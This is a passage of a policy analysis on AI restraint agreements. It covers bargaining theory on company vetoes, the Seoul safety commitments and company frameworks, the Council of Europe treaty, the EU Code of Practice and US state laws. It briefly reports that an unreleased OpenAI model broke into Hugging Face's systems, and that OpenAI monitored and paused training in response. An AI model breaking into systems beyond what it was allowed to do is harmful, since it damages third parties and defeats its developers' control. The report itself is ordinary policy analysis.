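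Company vetoes would probably help Washington more than Beijing. Putnam argues that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship find it harder to claim that domestic pressure rules out a deal. Chinese negotiators could not easily say that Alibaba would never allow a deal. They might instead insist that Washington settle matters with its companies before the talks began. Putnam notes that negotiators may make such a demand to keep the other side from citing domestic opposition.

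Governments would have more room to negotiate if the companies disagreed among themselves. In an example adapted from Putnam, one draft treaty caps training runs and another caps data centres. Suppose 45% of legislators want the training cap but prefer no deal to the data-centre cap, another 45% hold the opposite view, and the remaining 10% prefer the data-centre cap but would accept either. Each draft would win 55% of the vote. If 90% of legislators held the first view instead, only the training cap could pass. An industry split between companies that train models and companies that rent out data centres might divide a legislature in this way. The division helps only if both governments would accept either draft. Humphreys reaches a related conclusion in a formal model: negotiators gain from domestic unity on issues where they agree with each other, and from domestic division where they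 disagree.

### An invented example

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of a company veto. The scale of strictness runs from 0 (no limit on AI development) to 100 (a complete halt to new frontier models).

The United States would accept any limit from 30 to 70 in strictness, and China any limit from 40 to 60. Neither would accept a weaker limit, because it would not justify the cost of inspections. The frontier companies, acting as a group, would accept nothing stricter than 35.

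If only the governments have to consent, they can agree on anything from 40 to 60. If the companies have a veto, there is no deal, because the strictest limit the companies would accept is weaker than the weakest one China would accept.

Governments could raise the companies' maximum in two ways. They could offer a side payment, such as public contracts or compensation for unused chips. Suppose this adds 10 points. They could also guarantee that every rival, including those in China, would face the same limit. Suppose this adds 15 points, because a company's fears are largely about losing its position to a competitor.

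| Situation | Strictest limit the companies would accept | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|
| No company veto | 35, but their consent is not needed | 40 to 60 |
| Company veto | 35 | None |
| Veto with a side payment | 45 | 40 to 45 |
| Veto with a guarantee about rivals | 50 | 40 to 50 |
| Veto with both | 60 | 40 to 60 |

A side payment worth 4 points would achieve nothing, since the companies would still accept no more than 39. A payment above the 25 points in the last row would not help either, because China refuses anything above 60. If the companies had been willing to accept 65 from the start, they would have been what Tsebelis calls "absorbed", meaning that their veto would not have affected the outcome.

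The example also illustrates the Schelling conjecture. If the negotiators always split the difference, they settle on 50 without a company veto and on 45 with a veto and a guarantee. A government that privately wanted a weak limit would welcome that result, but anyone who wanted the treaty to reduce the danger from AI would count it as a loss.

A threat could work as well as a payment. If Congress were ready to impose a limit of 50 on American companies without any treaty, those companies would have little reason to veto a treaty that also held their Chinese competitors to the same limit. The threat makes having no deal worse for the American companies. But it has to be credible, and the companies would lobby against any such bill.

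The guarantee about rivals is what Putnam calls synergistic linkage, because it offers domestic groups something that their own government could not provide alone. A treaty can limit training in China, which Congress cannot do. The guarantee's value depends on how well compliance can be verified. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines AI agreements that rely on controls built into chips, treats an agreement as most stable when the first state to defect gets the smallest increase in its chance of winning the race. A company could apply the same test to its competitors. If a rival could gain a decisive lead by cheating for three months, the guarantee would be worth far less than 15 points.

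A company's support for a treaty also does not ensure that everyone will keep it. In some of the 2024 role-playing exercises, the United States and China led a treaty that the companies supported. The organisers then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the players had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial AI research resources chose to defect. This is weak evidence about how often real governments or companies would cheat, because only a few games reached such an agreement and the players had much less at stake.

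### How long a working deal would take

Putting a restraint agreement into effect takes time for talks, ratification and implementation, which includes writing regulations, registering chips and starting inspections. Including companies in the talks would probably lengthen them, since companies would bring more demands and need approval from their own boards. It might shorten ratification and implementation if the companies had already settled their objections and helped design the inspections. The chemical industry's support for the chemical weapons treaty in the US Senate is a well-known example of companies helping with ratification.

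These invented figures show how the trade could work:

| Stage | Governments only | Companies at the table |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | 8 months | 14 months |
| Ratification | 14 months | 9 months |
| Implementation | 14 months | 7 months |
| Total | 36 months | 30 months |

In this case, including the companies adds 6 months to the talks but saves 12 months later. With the companies included, the talks could last up to 20 months before the whole process took longer than it would without them. But a government that judged progress by the signing date would see only the delay.

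The total time matters because AI improves while governments prepare. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues estimate, the computing needed for a given capability would fall to about one-sixteenth of its original level in 30 months and to one twenty-seventh in 36. A computing cap set at the negotiators' first meeting would therefore allow much more capable models by the time it took effect.

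The comparison changes if either process can fail. Suppose that without the companies' support, the Senate had a one-in-four chance of rejecting the first text, and that new talks and a second, successful vote would take 22 more months. The average time would rise by five and a half months, to 41 and a half. If the companies took part in the talks, the greater danger might be that the talks never finished, as in the example where no limit was acceptable to everyone, so there would be no ratification to speed up.

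The stages can also overlap. Governments could agree on the main limit between themselves, then work out inspections with the companies while legislators considered the treaty. This would keep much of the saving in implementation without delaying the talks. It would help less with ratification, because the companies would still have a reason to fight a limit they had not accepted.

### Ten actors and forty-five relations

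Adding companies multiplies the number of relations that negotiators have to manage. A group of *n* actors has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 bilateral relations. Two governments, as in the 2026 talks between the United States and China, have one. Two governments and eight companies have 45: one between the governments, 16 between a government and a company, and 28 between companies.

This count overstates the difficulty of negotiating if the companies act as a bloc. There would be three actors and three relations if all eight sent one delegation, or four actors and six relations if the American and Chinese companies formed separate blocs. The companies would still have to settle their differences, but they could do much of that before the governments met, and they could decide by vote.

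If the bloc's voting rule required every company to agree, each would still be a veto player, and the bloc would only move the obstacle into its own internal negotiations. Tsebelis cites the European Union's change from unanimity to qualified majority voting in its Council under the Single European Act of 1987. Hundreds of new laws followed, and member states completed the single market within five years. A majority of AI companies could similarly overrule one that held out, but only if that company had agreed in advance to accept the result. The companies would also need legal protection, because antitrust law forbids competitors to agree among themselves to limit output.

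## The company pledges made at the Seoul summit

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 AI companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies signed in their own names and promised, among other things, to stop work on any model whose risks they could not keep within limits. The summit was the second in a series of international meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023.

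Bargaining over a shared limit on AI would have taken a long time with so many participants. The Seoul commitments avoided most of that bargaining because each company promised to set its own limit.

AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists the first signatories. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. The American companies Magic and Nvidia and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among the 20 signatories.

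### What the states signed

Governments signed documents in Seoul that were separate from the company pledges. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to work together on AI safety and to set up a network of government safety institutes, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. In a ministerial statement, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, including the point at which a model's capabilities would pose such a risk without safeguards, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the United States as a signatory, but not China.

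None of these documents created obligations between a state and a company. The ministerial statement gave governments no right to complain if Google ignored its commitments, and companies could not hold the ministers to producing their thresholds. Zhipu's position was even more unusual because it made commitments at the summit but its own government did not join the ministers' statement.

The companies agreed that their thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". If the states had later agreed on a common threshold, the companies would already have promised to bring their own into line with it, although "should" made the promise a weak one. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no common threshold for the companies to align with.

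### The promises and their loopholes

The commitments are grouped under three "outcomes". Companies are to manage the risks of their frontier models, be accountable for doing so, and be open about it with outsiders. The first outcome contains most of the substance. It requires a company to assess the severe risks of a model, decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, explain how it will stay below that level, and not develop or deploy the model if it can't. Each company also promised that by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, it would publish a safety framework setting all this out.

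Nearly every step leaves the judgement to the company:

| Promise | What the company decides for itself |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment, and before and during training | Assessment around training is only "as appropriate", and so is taking account of outside evaluators' results. |
| Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable | It chooses the thresholds. Its home government contributes "as appropriate". |
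| Continue only if the remaining risk stays below the thresholds | The company itself assesses the remaining risk. |
| "In the extreme", do not develop or deploy the model at all | It judges whether any safeguard could bring the risk down far enough. |
| Report publicly on how it is keeping the commitments | It may withhold whatever would increase risk, or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. |
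| Explain how outsiders take part in its assessments | It need only explain how, "if at all", they do. |

The promise not to develop is still striking because it covers training as well as sales and has no exception for a company whose rivals keep developing. But its force depends entirely on where each company sets its threshold. G42, for example, monitors whether a model could help someone with only introductory biology develop a biological weapon. Under its framework, Meta assesses how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. On a natural reading, a capability that a competitor's model already offers would not count for Meta, however dangerous it was. The two companies could therefore test the same model, follow their own frameworks and reach opposite decisions about releasing it.

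The companies also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the changes publicly. That was reasonable in 2024, when nobody knew how to measure many of these risks. But it also allowed a company to loosen its framework and argue that it was still keeping the commitments.

### Who delivered

The evaluation group METR, which introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, has tracked them since. Its first survey, in August 2024, covered three. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 12. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names the signatories that had not published a framework.

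| Record | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before signing | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google (a few days before the summit) |
| Published one after the summit, by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
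| Published none | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Several companies published their safety frameworks in the last days before the Paris summit. xAI published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a revised version within three months but took about six.

Twelve of the 20 signatories published frameworks, but the pledge does not explain all 12, because the three leading American developers already had frameworks when they signed. Its effect is clearer among companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which had not published one before, though some might have done so anyway once their competitors had.

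A pledge may mostly identify companies that were already willing to do what it requires, rather than change how companies behave. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on an earlier set of promises, made to the American government from July 2023 onwards. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, took the top six places, each scoring at least 66%. First-round signatories generally scored higher than later ones, and the study suggests this is because their existing business practices were closer to what the pledge required.

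None of the Chinese signatories has published a framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 2026, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework more than a year after the deadline. Mistral, the only European company among the nine, had none either.

### What the frameworks contained

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group that monitors AI companies, published grades for the 16 original signatories. It concluded that ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed to fulfil every part of the commitment in public. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

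In its December 2025 edition, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. The count of capability thresholds slightly understates compliance, since the Seoul text lets a company define its thresholds in other ways. Halting development was the strongest promise the companies made in Seoul, but only eight of the 20 signatories had written down when they would do it.

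Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the same 12 frameworks in more detail, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that the criteria set a demanding standard for a young industry, but they also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. That is three times the median, so most of the companies could have done much better by adopting existing practices.

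The low scores have a lot to do with how much the Seoul text left companies to decide. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and it was often unclear who could make or veto that decision. Seven of the 12 scored zero for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also noticed that several companies measured their models' risk relative to that of competitors' models, which could let the whole industry lower its standards without any company appearing to.

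The Seoul commitments are vague, which makes it hard to establish that a company has broken them, as a dispute over Google showed. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a safety report. It published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller one after that. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of violating its commitments. They objected to the delay and to how little Google had disclosed about outside testing. Google replied that it was fulfilling the commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

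The parliamentarians had a fair complaint about the spirit of the pledge. The companies had agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits, and such a report is most useful before millions of people start using the model. But the commitments set no deadline for it. They include outside testing for severe and novel threats, but don't specify how much a company must disclose about that testing. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right. The British government had announced the pledge but had no role in judging compliance, and the letter had no formal consequence.

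### Promises that depend on rivals

The commitments say nothing about what a company should do if its competitors ignore theirs. The companies soon supplied their own answers.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund trace how this exception grew in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The second version of the policy, which appeared five months after Seoul, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* introduced a similar clause, under which OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm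 that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Measures that Anthropic had once presented as its own commitments became recommendations for the whole industry. The policy now promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could greatly accelerate AI research, only in certain circumstances:

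| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none of them will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument themselves | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay if it has to |
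| Strong evidence that one of them has a much better safeguard at a similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| None of these | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row covers a close race in which somebody is careless, which is the most dangerous situation and the one where a restraint agreement would matter most.

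Critics and defenders disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was already conditional, and they had doubted that the company would ever act on it. They think it is better to admit a constraint than to leave a promise in place that nobody will follow. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to hide that a model had crossed a threshold, because declaring it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt. Others felt misled, including one critic in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* who recalled that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy as depending on what other companies did. Williams and Freund concede that many people understood the pause as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

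It is just as hard to say whether the change broke the Seoul commitments. Anthropic published its reasons, as the commitments require of a company that changes its approach. But the promise not to develop a model with intolerable risks was the least conditional sentence in the document, and making it depend on what competitors do is more than a change of method.

Anthropic's new policy sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe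 from those models was low.

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security projects, much closer monitoring of its own AI development, and risk reports that outsiders review, but it does not by itself commit the company to stop. With OpenAI and Google building models of similar strength, Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor was close, and it would need unusual access to show that all of them were safe. The declaration fits Williams and Freund's point about concealment, because a company can more easily admit that it has reached a threshold when doing so no longer obliges it to halt.

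OpenAI's record in 2026 is better evidence that a pledge can restrain a company. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards even during development once a model reaches "Critical" capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August, OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and kept many Astra experiments on hold until they met stricter security rules. The new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much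 computing as the work being monitored.

These were real sacrifices, and OpenAI made them without any agreement that its rivals would do the same. But it is difficult to tell how much the framework contributed, because OpenAI's model had just attacked another firm in the Hugging Face incident, which gave the company other reasons to be careful. OpenAI also decided by itself when to stop and when to resume. By 1 September it had confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, and its *Path to Astra* described the safeguards for the model's release.

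Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework just as models approached the most serious thresholds. There was also a dispute about who would apply the rules. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company denied this and said the team remained.

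Overall, the companies now explain more about the dangers of their models but make weaker promises to stop. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. Yet Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and models used only inside the company, and Meta's framework had become more detailed about how a catastrophe might happen. Anthropic's risk reports are also new.

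Some of what the companies promised in Seoul has become law. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the EU uses similar documents to check compliance with its AI Act. Legislators have been more willing to require a framework than to set particular thresholds, and a developer in California still largely chooses its own thresholds. Anthropic has published a separate document for its legal obligations and still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so it can revise its more ambitious promises without changing the document it wrote for regulators.

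### The Chinese pledge and the New Delhi summit

China's AI Industry Alliance, a body close to the government's industry ministry, organised a separate pledge in December 2024. Seventeen Chinese companies signed it, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research.

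Much of the Chinese pledge resembles the Seoul text, especially on testing and security. But the Chinese companies did not promise to define an intolerable level of risk or to abandon a model that exceeded it, so the pledge offers little to a foreign government that wants assurance about restraint. Alibaba and DeepSeek did join it, although neither had joined the Seoul commitments.

Chinese companies may see less need for such promises because they expect the government to set the limits. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized deferring entirely to official guidance as "complete passivity". That deference could help a treaty, though, because American negotiators could concentrate on what Beijing requires of companies and whether it checks that they comply.

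By the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, company pledges had moved away from restraint. Companies made voluntary commitments to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages and cultural settings. These commitments may be useful to governments planning for changes in employment or to people who don't speak English, but they do not require a company to hold back a model. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in the same month.

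### Fast to sign, easy to revise

The companies had less than nine months between the Seoul announcement and the deadline. Within a month of that deadline, nine companies that had no framework before the summit had published one. They could do this without waiting for a legislature to approve anything or for inspectors to be trained. The pledge also made later legislation easier to write. The drafters of California's law on frameworks, which took effect in January 2026, more than a year and a half after the summit, could work from documents the companies had already written.

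The speed with which companies signed the Seoul pledges is a poor guide to how quickly they would sign a restraint agreement. In Seoul they could accept the text without knowing what they would have to give up, because they would choose the thresholds later. With a cap on training, they would know this from the first day, and the disagreements that the Seoul text postponed would come up during the negotiations.

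The pledge was weakest at holding companies to their promises when competition made those promises harder to keep. Anthropic had the highest-rated framework, but it dropped its promise to pause 21 months after Seoul. The company's explanation suggests what would have changed its decision. Under its current policy, Anthropic would delay if it had strong evidence that its competitors were equally careful. If OpenAI adopted the same rule, each company could wait indefinitely for the other to go first, even if both would prefer to slow down. They would need a third party to inspect both and require them to act at the same time. Anthropic makes a similar point in its policy, where it recommends that third parties oversee all frontier developers, but no company can promise that its rivals will cooperate with such oversight.

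## Laws and treaties that bind companies through governments

Binding companies through national law is attractive mainly because a government can inspect all of them and punish any that break the rules, which a company cannot do to its rivals. Europe and several American states now have laws or treaties of this kind for advanced AI, though none of them limits how capable a model may become.

### The treaty dispute over private companies

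The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. It requires states to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The hardest question in the talks was whether the treaty should cover private companies. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructed the two main positions from interviews with participants. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working on their behalf. Congress had passed no general AI law, and the Biden administration did not want to agree to rules it had no power to impose at home. Under the US position, a state could opt in to cover its other companies.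 The European Commission, negotiating for the EU's members, wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a state opted out.

The difference between the two versions is more political than legal, since either lets a state leave its companies out. As Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) pointed out, a government normally has to announce which parts of a treaty it will not apply, an embarrassment the American version would have spared it.

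The dispute peaked when the negotiating committee met in Strasbourg from 23 to 26 January 2024. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2024) records that delegations raised the need for a "comprehensive scope". Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) more bluntly reports a stalemate, with the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatening not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. Of these five, only the United Kingdom was a Council member with a vote.

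The threat worked because the EU had little to lose from a weak treaty. Its own AI Act was about to regulate companies in all 27 member states whatever the treaty required. Hoxtell found that European negotiators therefore accepted a weaker treaty to get more signatures, above all the American one.

Ævarsdóttir (2024), who followed the talks for the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, lists several proposed compromises in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. A draft from December 2023 offered two options, equal treatment of public and private bodies or weaker duties for private ones. Opt-out clauses appeared just before the last full meeting in March. The drafting group then produced a different text at the end, too late for the other participants to analyse or debate it.

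Under the final article 3, each state must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. It must also "address risks and impacts" from all other companies' AI, and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) accepts that such measures may be voluntary and need no new legislation. A government might therefore cite its companies' Seoul pledges as part of its compliance.

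Ævarsdóttir called this an "à la carte" system and a significant loophole. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) unanimously urged member states to apply the treaty to companies in full. Hoxtell considers the result a victory for the American opt-in. That is broadly right, but the Europeans did get a requirement that each party address its private sector in some way and report on what it has done.

Other exemptions would matter more for restraint. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to work that protects their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption would cover most of a frontier training run, so a company could build a very dangerous model and come under the treaty only when it released the model.

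Companies played a small part in the negotiations. Civil society and industry had 68 observers, including people from Meta, Microsoft and IBM, but governments kept them out of the drafting group. Company attendance dropped after a draft came out in July 2023, because they could see that the treaty would create no direct duties for them. The American delegation was also already defending the position that suited the companies best. Their good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how they would treat a treaty that stopped them from training their next model.

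The treaty is still not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. China never took part in the talks.

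Three signatories have declared what they will do about companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will rely on the AI Act. So for companies selling in the EU, the treaty mostly restates a law they must already obey.

### A code that companies sign, with a law behind it

The AI Act places duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which companies may sign.

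Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with contributions from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. Work began in September 2024. Companies commented on successive drafts and met the experts in workshops, but had no vote on the text. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers had their own workshops and so got better access than other participants.

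The experts missed a deadline in May 2025 and delivered the final text on 10 July, three weeks before the Act's duties began (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). A day after publication, Google, Meta and OpenAI were still studying the text, and the industry group CCIA Europe complained of disproportionate burdens, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. Companies that refused to sign would still be bound by the Act. If the Code had failed, the Commission could have written binding rules itself, so companies had a reason to settle for a text they had helped to shape.

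Kroet (2025) reported that the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI had 26 signatories by 1 August 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) listed 21 in September 2026, plus xAI, which signed one of the code's three chapters.

| Position in September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others |
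| Signed only the chapter on safety and security | xAI |
| Not on the list | Meta, and Chinese developers including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu |

Mistral signed a code that requires a safety framework, although it had published none under the Seoul commitments.

The safety chapter covers much of the same ground as the Seoul text but in more detail. A signatory must define in advance which risks it will accept, and it may proceed with development or release only if it judges the risks acceptable. It still chooses the thresholds itself but must explain them to a regulator. It must report a serious incident within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. It must also name who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four such responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.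 Assurance includes internal audit, which the companies' own frameworks often lack.

A company that signs gains mostly convenience. It can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, and the Commission promises it less paperwork and more legal certainty. It also joins a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that discusses how to apply the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act does allow the Commission to consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

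Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still binds Meta, which must prove its compliance in some other way. xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright.

The regulator's powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and apply to companies that refused to sign as well as to signatories. Gao Ya (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the AI Office can demand documents, test a model, order a company to correct a problem and have a model taken off the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore owe €1.2 billion.

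The EU has few staff to use these powers. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) found only 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, although Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the EU learned of it from a company blog post, according to Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act. Gao quotes Benifei urging the AI Office to act on its own initiative more often. The office has not been idle, though, as Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reported that it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, only three weeks after its powers began.

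The Code falls between a pledge and a linked agreement. Companies sign it in their own names, but they ultimately answer for breaches of the Act. In a restraint agreement, the same arrangement would suit inspections better than the limit itself. A company could sign up to a standard method of proving how it uses its chips, or persuade the regulator that its own method is as good, but it could not sensibly propose its own alternative to a cap on training.

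### Three American state laws

California's first attempt to regulate frontier models was SB 1047, introduced in February 2024. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required yearly outside audits. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom then appointed an expert group, whose report recommended more transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, turned much of that advice into SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and Newsom signed in September 2025.

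SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists the Act's deadlines and the fine for a first offence.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
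| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it, and review it every year | Publish it |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million for each violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California's SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. This rule would have settled the dispute over Google's delay in publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. British parliamentarians could only write a letter about that delay, whereas California's attorney general could sue over a similar one under SB 53.

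Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so the law covers some systems before they are released to customers. It protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles the other two laws and takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, beginning in 2028.

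Each law made compulsory something that careful companies already did, or said they did. California required safety frameworks, New York shortened the deadline for disclosing incidents, and Illinois required outside checks, which the Seoul commitments had left optional.

However, a company that must follow its framework can still rewrite it. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. If Anthropic had put its old promise to pause in its California framework, it could still have dropped the promise in February 2026, but it could have been fined for breaking the promise before changing the text.

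### From proposal to enforceable duty

The American laws took one to two years. The European ones took much longer.

| Instrument | Starting point | When it binds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Committee set up to study a treaty, September 2019 | Not yet in force | More than seven years so far |
| AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Commission's proposal for the Act, April 2021 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 51 months to duties, 63 to fines |
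| SB 53 | Introduced January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months, or 23 counting from SB 1047 |
| RAISE Act | Introduced March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | About half a year from signature to the first duties |

Bargaining over the text accounted for little of the treaty's delay. Hoxtell dates serious negotiations from spring 2023, partly because the Commission held them back until it had a mandate, and the text was ready in March 2024. The 46 member states and many observers therefore took about a year to negotiate it. Preparation had taken more than three years, and ratification has now taken more than two. Keeping companies out of the drafting group may have saved some weeks of talks. Including them probably would not have sped up ratification, since they were not the ones delaying it.

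The Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them during the long process of passing it. At the pace of algorithmic progress that Scher and colleagues estimate, the computing needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of more than 300 in 63 months. A fixed computing cap that took that long to enforce would be almost useless by then. The Commission can adjust the Act's threshold without new legislation, and a restraint law would need the same flexibility.

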